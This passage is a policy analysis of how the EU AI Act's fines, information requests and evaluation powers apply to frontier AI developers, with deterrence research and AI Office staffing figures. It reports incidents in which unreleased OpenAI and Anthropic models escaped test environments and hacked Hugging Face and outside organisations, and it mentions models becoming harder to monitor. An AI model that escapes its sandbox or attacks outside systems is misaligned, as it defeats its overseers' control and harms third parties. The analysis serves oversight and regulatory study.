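These are maximums, and the actual fine could be much lower. The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code. Whether fines of this size would deter a developer depends on what it would lose by opening the model.

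Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can run to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The 21-day minimum doesn't apply to requests for access, whose deadline the Commission sets separately. The developer has a right to see the documents behind the findings, although only its outside lawyers and experts may see some of the confidential ones. The Commission can then issue its decision, and the developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

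The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct stops if it was continuing. Various steps restart the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue. Suppose a developer refuses access until 1 March 2027 and then grants it. The Commission normally has until about 1 March 2032 to fine the developer. If it requests information about the refusal on 1 March 2030, the deadline moves to 2035. Further restarts can't push the deadline past 1 March 2037, ten years after the refusal ended, not counting any time the case spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

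A developer can't escape a fine by stalling, because the time limit for imposing one doesn't start until it stops refusing. But a developer might replace its best model several times before the Commission finished a case about one of them. A fine in 2032 would punish a refusal in 2027 without revealing what the model could do then.

### What if the developer keeps refusing?

A developer could pay a single fine and still keep the model closed. Regulators often address this with periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day or week a company fails to comply.

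Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only in passing. It sets out what the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but the sentence that grants the power to punish mentions only fines. The Implementing Regulation also refers to periodic penalties several times in its rules on time limits, but it doesn't create them or set a rate.

The law is much clearer about refusals involving certain AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, strengthened the AI Office's powers over these systems. A system is a product built around a model, as ChatGPT is built around OpenAI's models. The office now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, one of the new provisions, explicitly allows daily penalties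 against companies that refuse an investigation, an inspection or a request for information about such a system. The limit appears to be 5% of average daily turnover for each day, though the article is clumsily worded.

For the developer with a turnover of €30 billion, that would be about €4.1 million a day. After 219 days the total would pass €900 million, the maximum single fine for refusing access to a model, and it would keep rising. The same legislators included no equivalent provision in Article 101. A court could reasonably conclude that they didn't give the Commission the power to impose daily penalties for models, although the Commission could cite the stray references to argue otherwise.

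Without daily penalties, the Commission would need other ways to increase the pressure. It could demand access again, with a new deadline, and fine the developer again for missing it. The developer would reply that this punished it twice for the same refusal, and Article 101 doesn't settle the point. The Commission could also take the length of the refusal into account when setting the first fine, but this would do nothing about refusal that continued afterwards. Or it could request the model's withdrawal from the EU market. That would be a much greater threat to a company with many European customers, but the penalty for ignoring the request would again be a fine.

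Oddly, the AI Office may therefore be able to put more pressure on a developer over its chatbot than over the model inside it. It might learn something about the model by investigating the chatbot, but Article 75c does not plainly entitle it to the model's weights.

### Is evaluation now obligatory and persistent?

EU law has largely made the developer's own testing a lasting obligation. Article 55 requires it whether or not the Commission is paying attention, and a change of chief executive doesn't remove the duty. A signatory could leave the Code, and with it the commitment to use outside evaluators, but it would still have to satisfy Article 55 some other way.

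A developer must open its model to the regulator on demand, but Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models without requiring it to. The Act sets no minimum number of evaluations and no schedule for them. The power lasts until someone changes the law, but its use depends on officials deciding each time that an evaluation is worth the effort.

Another weakness is that the Commission's right to demand access seems to begin, in most cases, only when the developer releases the model in the EU. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research or development before they go on the market. By contrast, AISI began its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent before either product was released, when OpenAI could still redesign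 its safeguards.

It isn't entirely clear how far the Commission can act before a model is released. Developers must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should know about a launch in advance. It can then start a dialogue with the developer, and an interim order could in theory delay the release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission might therefore be able to apply the Act to a powerful model that a company uses internally but hasn't released, though the developer would probably contest this. The Commission's guidelines wouldn't settle the dispute, because only the Court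 of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This delay probably matters little for checking the most capable models, because developers have since replaced their best models from that period, but the older ones may still have many users.

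The events of September 2026 show how much the Commission's power over a model depends on its release in Europe. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it probably wasn't on the EU market and the Commission probably couldn't have demanded access to it. The Commission could have demanded access to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol once their developers offered them in Europe. From then on, a White House request to withhold them would have given Anthropic and OpenAI no defence under Article 101. But the Commission's testers would have been examining models that customers were already using.

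## What has the Commission done with its powers since August 2026?

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies. It had also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents and was preparing formal investigations of both companies. It had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92 or a fine on any developer of general-purpose models.

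### The August requests

The Commission started with discussions. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, officials said they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organisations, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first of these hacks with silence, Soares reported.

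On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not very simple. He had found the office very cooperative until then, but now it expected companies to have worked out whether their models posed a systemic risk, drafted their documents, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

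Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It was not yet asking for access of its own.

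The Commission sent questions about copyright to a larger group of more than 30 companies. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published a thin one or none. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to companies that hadn't published a summary or had ignored its informal questions.

The Commission probably sent its safety questions to only some of the top developers, as Virkkunen said. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, which could be read as meaning that all of them had to account for dangerous models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen's account fits with Mätzler's remark that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under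 Article 55. Virkkunen also said that the safety request skipped some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

The word "simple" may matter too. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. Euractiv described a similar process for the August letters, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't spell out these two steps, but if the Commission follows them, a company could leave the August letter unanswered without risking a fine until it received a second request.

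### The October requests

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the experts discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and whether models were becoming harder to monitor. According to Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests dealt partly with whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

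The Commission at first refused to name any company that had received a binding request. By 12 October Virkkunen had confirmed in an interview that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two American companies over the summer's hacks. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

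It isn't clear how much of this was new. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, the same topics she had given Euractiv in August. Some of the October coverage may therefore describe the August letters, with names attached for the first time.

The Commission does seem to have sent a second round of questions, though. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. These questions are much more pointed than the August ones, and the one about effects in the EU looks like preparation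 for a dispute over whether the Act applies.

Both companies replied. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the replies were frank or just long.

### Investigations in preparation

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

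If the Commission had only sent requests, it hadn't demanded access to either company's models under Article 92. It also couldn't have fined either company yet, because it hadn't opened proceedings.

The spokesperson's statement doesn't cover other developers, but nothing public suggests that an evaluation is under way. The Commission must consult the board of member states before an evaluation. The board met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of the Commission's account of that meeting covers autonomous vehicles, AI literacy and new rules of procedure but doesn't mention an evaluation. The Commission could, however, consult the board confidentially.

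In an open letter that Uuk also described, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with every later step the Act allows, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They argued that the most demanding duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations.

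### Does the Act cover a failure in testing?

The possible investigations depend on whether the AI Act applies to incidents during testing, which is legally unsettled. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

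Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He thinks the law's drafters never imagined this problem.

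The Act's definitions support him. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in development, and a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), combines it with two others. A provider, the Act's term for a developer with duties, is someone who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first making it available for distribution or use in the EU. On this reading, a developer's duties for a model begin only when the developer offers it to someone, and a model that breaks out by itself hasn't been offered to anyone. The Act's definition of "putting into service" also refers to a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack Hugging Face.

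The Commission accepts part of this. An anonymous official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having a law, but it doesn't show that the EU has one. The Act's duties depend on whether a developer placed a model on the market, which is different from harming the market. Courts are also usually reluctant to interpret a law broadly when the result is a penalty.

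A better argument relies on the exception for real-world testing. A model that attacks a real company is no longer in a simulation, even if its developer thought it was. Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter and works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data about how a system performs its intended purpose. That describes a planned trial, so an accidental break-in doesn't fit it well.

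The Commission also told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. It will decide case by case. The Commission's earlier guidance on models that developers build into their own products gives this reading some support. The argument would be stronger if a developer had been using the unreleased model for ordinary business, such as writing the company's code. But if every internal test counted as placing a model on the market, the research exemption would cover very little.

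Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, said assessing incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He believes the existing Act should be able to regulate frontier models, but thinks legislators will have to update it if the exemption covers models that escape and enter the market on their own.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. That would make it slightly awkward for the company to defend itself later by arguing that the Act had nothing to do with the incident, although the notification isn't an admission that the Act applies. A careful lawyer might advise notifying just in case.

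Scannell's reading of the text seems better, at least if the Commission wants to punish the escapes themselves. But it may not need to, because both companies sell other models in Europe that Article 55 plainly covers. An escape during a test is evidence about how a company assesses risks and secures its computers, and the company probably uses many of the same people and methods for the models it sells. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same failure affected a released model. Its questions about how the two companies have changed their practices would help it show this.

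With this route, the Commission would have to prove a weakness in a product that may never have hurt anyone, and the incident that everyone is worried about would become background evidence. The gap would also remain for a developer whose first dangerous model escapes before the company has released anything in Europe.

### How long do the Commission's cases take?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to what might happen next. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, many of them American, through a similar sequence of information requests, formal proceedings, preliminary findings and decisions. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's 3%.

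Its best-known case concerns X, formerly Twitter:

| Step | Date | Time since the case opened |
|---|---|---|
| First request for information | 12 October 2023 | |
| Formal proceedings open | 18 December 2023 | |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 7 months |
| Fine of €120 million | 5 December 2025 | nearly 24 months |

The Commission has begun enforcing the AI Act about as quickly as it began enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA). It sent its first requests under the AI Act 22 days after its powers took effect. Under the DSA, it wrote to X about seven weeks after the largest platforms' duties began and opened a case against the company after nearly four months. If it opened an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026, it would have taken only slightly longer than it did with X.

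The Commission has shown that it will promptly use the power that takes it the least effort, against American and Chinese companies alike, but four months is much too short to show whether it will ever demand a model's weights or impose a fine. At the same stage, the Commission had one open case under the DSA and had made no decisions, and its first DSA fine was still two years away. If a case against OpenAI opened in December 2026 and took as long as the X case, the decision would come near the end of 2028. The lack of a fine so far is therefore almost no evidence about the Commission's resolve, though the lack of an evaluation is slightly better evidence, because the Commission can order one without opening proceedings first.

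The X decision was partly about outside scrutiny. The DSA requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting this data themselves, and that X's application process put needless obstacles in their way. These violations accounted for €40 million of the fine. The rest was for a misleading system of blue "verified" checkmarks and an inadequate public archive of advertisements. When it issued the fine, the Commission was still investigating arguably the most serious part of the case, on illegal content and manipulation of information.

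The fine didn't give researchers access to X's data. The decision gave the company 90 working days to submit an action plan on data access and advertising, so full compliance would have produced only a plan by the spring of 2026, more than two years after the case opened. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. An appeal doesn't by itself suspend the duty to comply, and under the DSA the Commission can impose daily penalties on a platform that doesn't comply. It may not have that power over AI models.

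X's case is one of several over researchers' access that have been delayed. The Commission opened cases covering the same duty against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in April 2024, and reached preliminary findings against both in October 2025, after about 20 and 18 months.

But the Commission can move quickly when a company has little to gain by fighting. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it within two days. It also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August, 105 days after opening the case. The programme was a minor feature that TikTok had only recently launched in France and Spain. A frontier developer would probably fight much harder over its main product.

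The Commission has been willing to fine large American companies under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on competition. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, about 13 months after opening the cases. It fined Google in July 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### Fines imposed and fines collected

The record in data-protection law is more discouraging. National authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of the largest cases because many technology companies have their European headquarters there. By early 2026 it had imposed roughly €4 billion in fines, more than half the total for all of Europe, but had collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of what it had imposed.

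Most of the uncollected money is awaiting court decisions. The Irish regulator can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and a company can delay that for years by appealing. The regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, and in February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice was still ruling on whether WhatsApp could bring one of its challenges.

The Commission will probably do better than Ireland with AI fines. Its decisions are enforceable without a national court approving the amount, and in competition cases it normally requires a company that appeals to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. A developer would therefore have to set the money aside during its appeal. But Ireland's record is a reason to be careful with headline figures. A developer deciding whether to refuse access would consider when it might have to pay and how likely a court was to reduce the fine,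 as well as the 3% maximum.

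## When does the threat of a fine change what a company does?

A company has a financial reason to obey a rule when it expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. By that standard, the EU's fines are much better suited to deterring a developer from openly refusing access to a model than from testing the model badly and hiding it. In other industries, some fines have changed the behaviour of companies that never paid them, but a broad review of the research found no reliable effect from punishment alone.

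### The cost of breaking a rule

The standard theory comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other, in which people weigh what they could gain against what they could lose. A government can change that balance by spending more on catching offenders, increasing the punishment, or changing its form, for instance from a fine to prison.

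For a company, the theory predicts obedience when

p × F + L > G

- **p** is the probability of punishment. A regulator has to notice the offence, decide to act on it, and win if the company goes to court.
- **F** is the fine.
- **L** is whatever else the company can expect to lose, such as customers, after allowing for how likely those losses are.
- **G** is the gain from breaking the rule. It might be the money saved by skipping a test, or the extra sales from an earlier launch.

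A regulator that catches half as many offenders can keep the expected fine (p × F) the same by doubling the fine. Inspectors are expensive and a bigger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose, so under the theory, large fines and few inspectors tend to be the better choice.

The AI Act's cap limits how far the Commission can raise fines to make up for a low chance of punishment. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €30 billion can save €50 million by cutting corners in its safety tests, with a one-in-twenty chance of punishment. Leaving other losses aside, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion to outweigh the gain, but the maximum is €900 million.

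### Refusing access and hiding poor tests

The probabilities in the following example are illustrative, because the Commission has not yet fined any developer under the AI Act.

Suppose the same developer refuses to let the AI Office's testers use its model. The office knows about the refusal as soon as the deadline passes. If the Commission always responded with the maximum fine, the developer would expect to pay the full €900 million.

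Now suppose the developer gives its own safety testers too little time, then writes a report that makes their work look thorough. The Commission catches this one time in twenty and imposes half the maximum fine, or €450 million. The expected fine is then €22.5 million, which the developer's sales bring in in less than seven hours.

| | Refusing access | Hiding poor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fine | Close to 100% | 5% |
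| Size of the fine | €900 million | €450 million |
| Expected fine | Close to €900 million | €22.5 million |
| Value today if due in five years | About €560 million | About €14 million |

Most of the difference comes from the chance of getting caught. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum for hiding poor tests, the expected fine would be only €45 million.

The figure for refusal is an upper limit, because the Commission can know about a refusal and still punish it lightly or not at all. Its €500 million fine on Apple, for example, was well under half a percent of Apple's annual sales. If the Commission had only an even chance of imposing a fine for refusal, and set that fine at half the maximum, the expected fine would be €225 million, still ten times the expected fine for hiding poor tests.

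Developers can make this calculation too, so outright refusals will probably be rare. A developer that wanted to keep testers away from a problem would do better to answer late, interpret the request narrowly, or provide a version of the model that performs worse than the one customers use. These tactics are harder to spot than a refusal and easier to excuse as mistakes. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the access it receives, but it still has to notice when a developer doesn't meet them.

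Fining refusals can also help deter concealment, because testers with proper access are more likely to find what a developer has hidden. If access raised the chance of detection from one in twenty to one in four, the expected fine for hiding poor tests would rise from €22.5 million to €112.5 million without any change in the law. This may be the most useful effect of fining refusals, provided the testers know what to look for.

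### Delay and growth

A developer that refused access today might not pay a fine for years. If it can earn 10% a year on its money, it could cover a €900 million fine due in five years by setting aside about €560 million now. If the case took two years, like the Commission's case against X, it would have to set aside about €740 million.

Ten percent may be too low a discount rate for a frontier developer. If it expected to earn 30% a year by investing in new models, the five-year figure would fall to about €240 million. The executives who chose to refuse might also have left by then.

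Fast growth can weaken the threat of a fine. The cap is based on the preceding year's turnover, so a fine that looked large against last year's accounts may be manageable by the time it arrives.

But a fast-growing developer couldn't safely assume that stalling would save it money, because growth can also raise the maximum fine. In EU competition law, "the preceding year" normally means the year before the decision, not the year before the offence. If the courts read the AI Act in the same way, and the developer's turnover grew from €30 billion to €90 billion while the case was pending, the maximum fine would rise from €900 million to €2.7 billion. Even discounted at 10% a year for five years, that would be worth about €1.7 billion at the time of the refusal.

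### What one fine did to other paper mills

The theory assumes that companies have some idea how likely they are to be punished. In practice they have to guess, partly from what the regulator has done to other companies. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how American paper mills make this guess.

The study used records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills. Each mill had to measure its water pollution and report it every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited. They estimated how often mills would break their limits after a fine, and how often they would have done so if the regulator hadn't fined anyone. Both estimates allowed for differences between mills, states, years and seasons.

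A single fine against one mill reduced the rate of violations across its state by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the one fined. The effect fell to about 27% in the second year. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

Regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for 423 recorded violations. That is about one fine for every 18 violations, or $2,700 per violation, which a large mill could easily afford. A fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1% more.

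Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a fine shows every mill in the area that the regulator is willing to punish. It may also bring bad publicity and damage a mill's relations with the regulator. If AI developers react the same way, the Commission's first fine could influence all of them, even if it is far below the maximum. But the Commission would have to keep imposing fines, because the effect on the mills more than halved within two years. If later cases take as long as the X case, the effect of one fine could fade before the Commission imposes another.

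The study may overstate the effect of fines, because regulators didn't choose whom to fine at random and may have acted when violations were unusually common and about to fall anyway. The researchers' statistical controls reduce this problem but probably don't remove it. The mills were also reporting a measured quantity, and their employees could go to prison for deliberately falsifying it. AI developers have no equally simple monthly figure to report, so the study is much better evidence about visible offences than about hidden ones.

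### What random inspections did

Regulators sometimes choose which workplaces to inspect at random, which makes it easier to tell whether an inspection caused any later improvement. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly inspected with 409 similar ones that it hadn't inspected. All were in dangerous industries.

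Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections had reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business. Levine (2012), presenting the study to Congress, said the improvement lasted at least five years.

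He called the study a randomized trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor rated its evidence as only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the full list of workplaces that had entered the lottery, so they assembled the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited.

A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports the result. It examined inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had allocated at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The study estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good. The AI Office faces a similar choice, since its staff can examine only a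 few models closely.

These are studies of inspections, so fines may explain only part of the effect. An inspector can also point out a hazard the employer hadn't noticed, or order a repair. The closest equivalent under the AI Act is an evaluation of a model, which could lead a developer to fix a weakness without any fine.

Levine also mentioned that in the late 1980s OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large factories for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled, apparently because the factories began recording injuries they had previously left out. Heavy fines can therefore discourage companies from hiding problems, at least when an inspector can compare the records with what happened. A rise in reported AI incidents after a fine could also be a sign that the fine worked.

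Results elsewhere vary widely. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces. The two most recent studies suggested a reduction of only 11%. Inspected workplaces also seemed to break fewer safety rules, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

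The review also includes several studies that found high penalties improved safety while low ones didn't, although one American study linked lower death rates to inspections and advice, not to higher penalties. Another study found that companies caught breaking rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. A developer fined for poor cybersecurity tests might similarly improve those tests and neglect the ones for biological risks.

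### The studies that found little or nothing

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed research on how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate offences, from pollution to price-fixing. Across ten results from studies that measured punishment and offending by companies at roughly the same time, the average correlation between punishment and obedience was 0.08, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The plausible range was -0.02 to 0.18, so the true effect could be modest or nonexistent. Two results from studies that followed companies over time showed a slight correlation in the opposite direction, though this could also be due to chance.

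Older studies, and studies that didn't control for other possible causes, tended to find that punishment had stronger effects, so weak methods have probably made it look more effective than it is.

Combinations of measures did a little better. Across six results for companies that faced several kinds of measure at once, the average correlation was 0.11, and its plausible range just excluded zero. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) drew on 58 studies and also found a consistent effect only when regulators combined several approaches. The two reviews share some researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

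These findings conflict less with the paper-mill study than they seem to. A fined mill improved barely more than its unfined neighbours, so a researcher who compared the two would have concluded that the fine did almost nothing, even though it reduced violations at both. Some studies in the reviews may have missed the effect of fines in this way. The reviews also mix offences that a regulator can easily measure with ones, like price-fixing, that companies take great care to hide.

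The weak results are still a good reason to doubt that the Commission could get companies to comply reliably just by announcing a large maximum fine. The better results for combined measures suggest that it should back its fines with evaluations and technical advice.

### Can a rich company just pay?

A fine of three percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. If testers might find something that would delay a major launch by a month, a developer's executives could reasonably decide to refuse them access and pay the fine. They would be treating the fine as a price, much as parents did in a well-known experiment when day-care centres began charging for late pickups.

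Economists don't always object when a company breaks a rule and pays the fine. If the fine equals the harm that the offence causes, the company will offend only when its gain is larger than the harm, and society as a whole may be no worse off. But a regulator has to estimate the harm to set such a fine, and a developer that refuses access to a model withholds the information needed to do that.

A regulator can discourage companies from repeatedly paying fines instead of complying by raising the fine each time, a policy that Shimshack and Ward trace to the economists Polinsky and Shavell. The Commission could start well below the AI Act's maximum and work upwards, but it would eventually reach the 3% cap. A company that could afford the maximum could then keep paying it, if the courts allowed repeated fines for the same refusal.

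The better reply to the objection is that the fine is only part of what a company loses. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares the effects of otherwise similar cases on either side of that cutoff. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. According to the American Economic Association's summary, violations at other companies within roughly three miles fell by 73%.

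Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried about how their own workers would respond. Workers have reason to care about a dangerous factory because they could be hurt in it. An AI developer's customers may care less if it refuses to cooperate with testers, since most of the people a dangerous model could hurt aren't the developer's customers. Banks, hospitals and governments might be more cautious, because they would have to explain their choice of supplier if something went wrong.

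Investors could matter more. Frontier developers need enormous sums for computers, and a public dispute with the Commission could make that money harder or more expensive to raise. This would hurt a developer about to seek funding much more than one with plenty of cash.

The largest additional loss would probably come from a demand to withdraw the model from the EU market. Suppose the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's €30 billion turnover. A three-month withdrawal would cost the developer up to €1.5 billion in sales, well above the maximum fine. If the developer thought there was a 10% chance of this, the expected cost of refusing access would rise by up to €150 million. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, but customers who switched to a competitor might not come back.

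The threat of a fine also depends on how much of a company's business is AI. Christoph's estimate that Alphabet could face a fine of more than €9 billion implies a turnover of over €300 billion, most of which comes from advertising and other established businesses. Suppose Alphabet and a specialist developer each sold €10 billion of AI services a year, and the specialist sold nothing else. The specialist's maximum fine would be €300 million, or 3% of its AI sales, while Alphabet's would be at least 90% of its AI sales. Alphabet may therefore have more reason to obey than specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it has more money, and the Commission would have to rely more on the threat of withdrawal when dealing with the specialists.

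## Can a regulator with limited technical depth use the access it compels?

The AI Office can probably use compelled access to examine a few models well, if it chooses them carefully and brings in outside help. It doesn't have the staff to examine every frontier model as thoroughly as AISI examined the safeguards on GPT-5. A legal demand can get testers the model, its records and the capacity to run it, but they still have to work out whether a low score means the model is harmless.

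Critics of the EU's approach can point out that the body that can demand a model's weights has about 40 people to study them, while AISI has far more skilled testers but can't demand anything. They can argue that a developer could open everything to the Commission, meet every deadline and never pay a fine, confident that the testers would miss whatever mattered. The threat of fines would then have secured full compliance, but the Commission would have learned very little. The public might be worse off than with no check at all if people took the lack of bad findings as proof of safety.

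### Staff, money and pay

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds. The evaluation and safety units seem to be the same unit, and the two sources may just count its staff differently. AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It now has more than 100 technical staff, over twice the EU unit's total staff.

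AISI also has more money than the AI Office. It started with £100 million, while the AI Office started with €46.5 million, which had to cover many duties besides testing. DSIT, AISI's parent department, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30. AISI has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, while the AI Office has said little publicly about the computing power its testers can use.

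CAISI has much less money. IFP, an American think tank, put CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year and estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Yet CAISI has carried out dozens of evaluations, so a small budget doesn't rule out useful testing. Most of those evaluations are not public, so it is hard to say how deep they went. In June Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

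The AI Office's pay makes hiring difficult. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. AISI can't match the companies either, but it pays more than most of the British civil service and can hire almost any nationality for many technical jobs. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and takes months to do so, and it has lost applicants as a result. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. The AI Office has still attracted some very good people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI.

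Pour Demain, a think tank that works on EU AI policy, wants the office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph writes. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The evaluation unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 staff between them in July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Reaching 160 would mean more than doubling the two units' combined staff, or more than quadrupling the evaluation unit's staff if the target covers only that unit.

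### Getting a model to show what it can do

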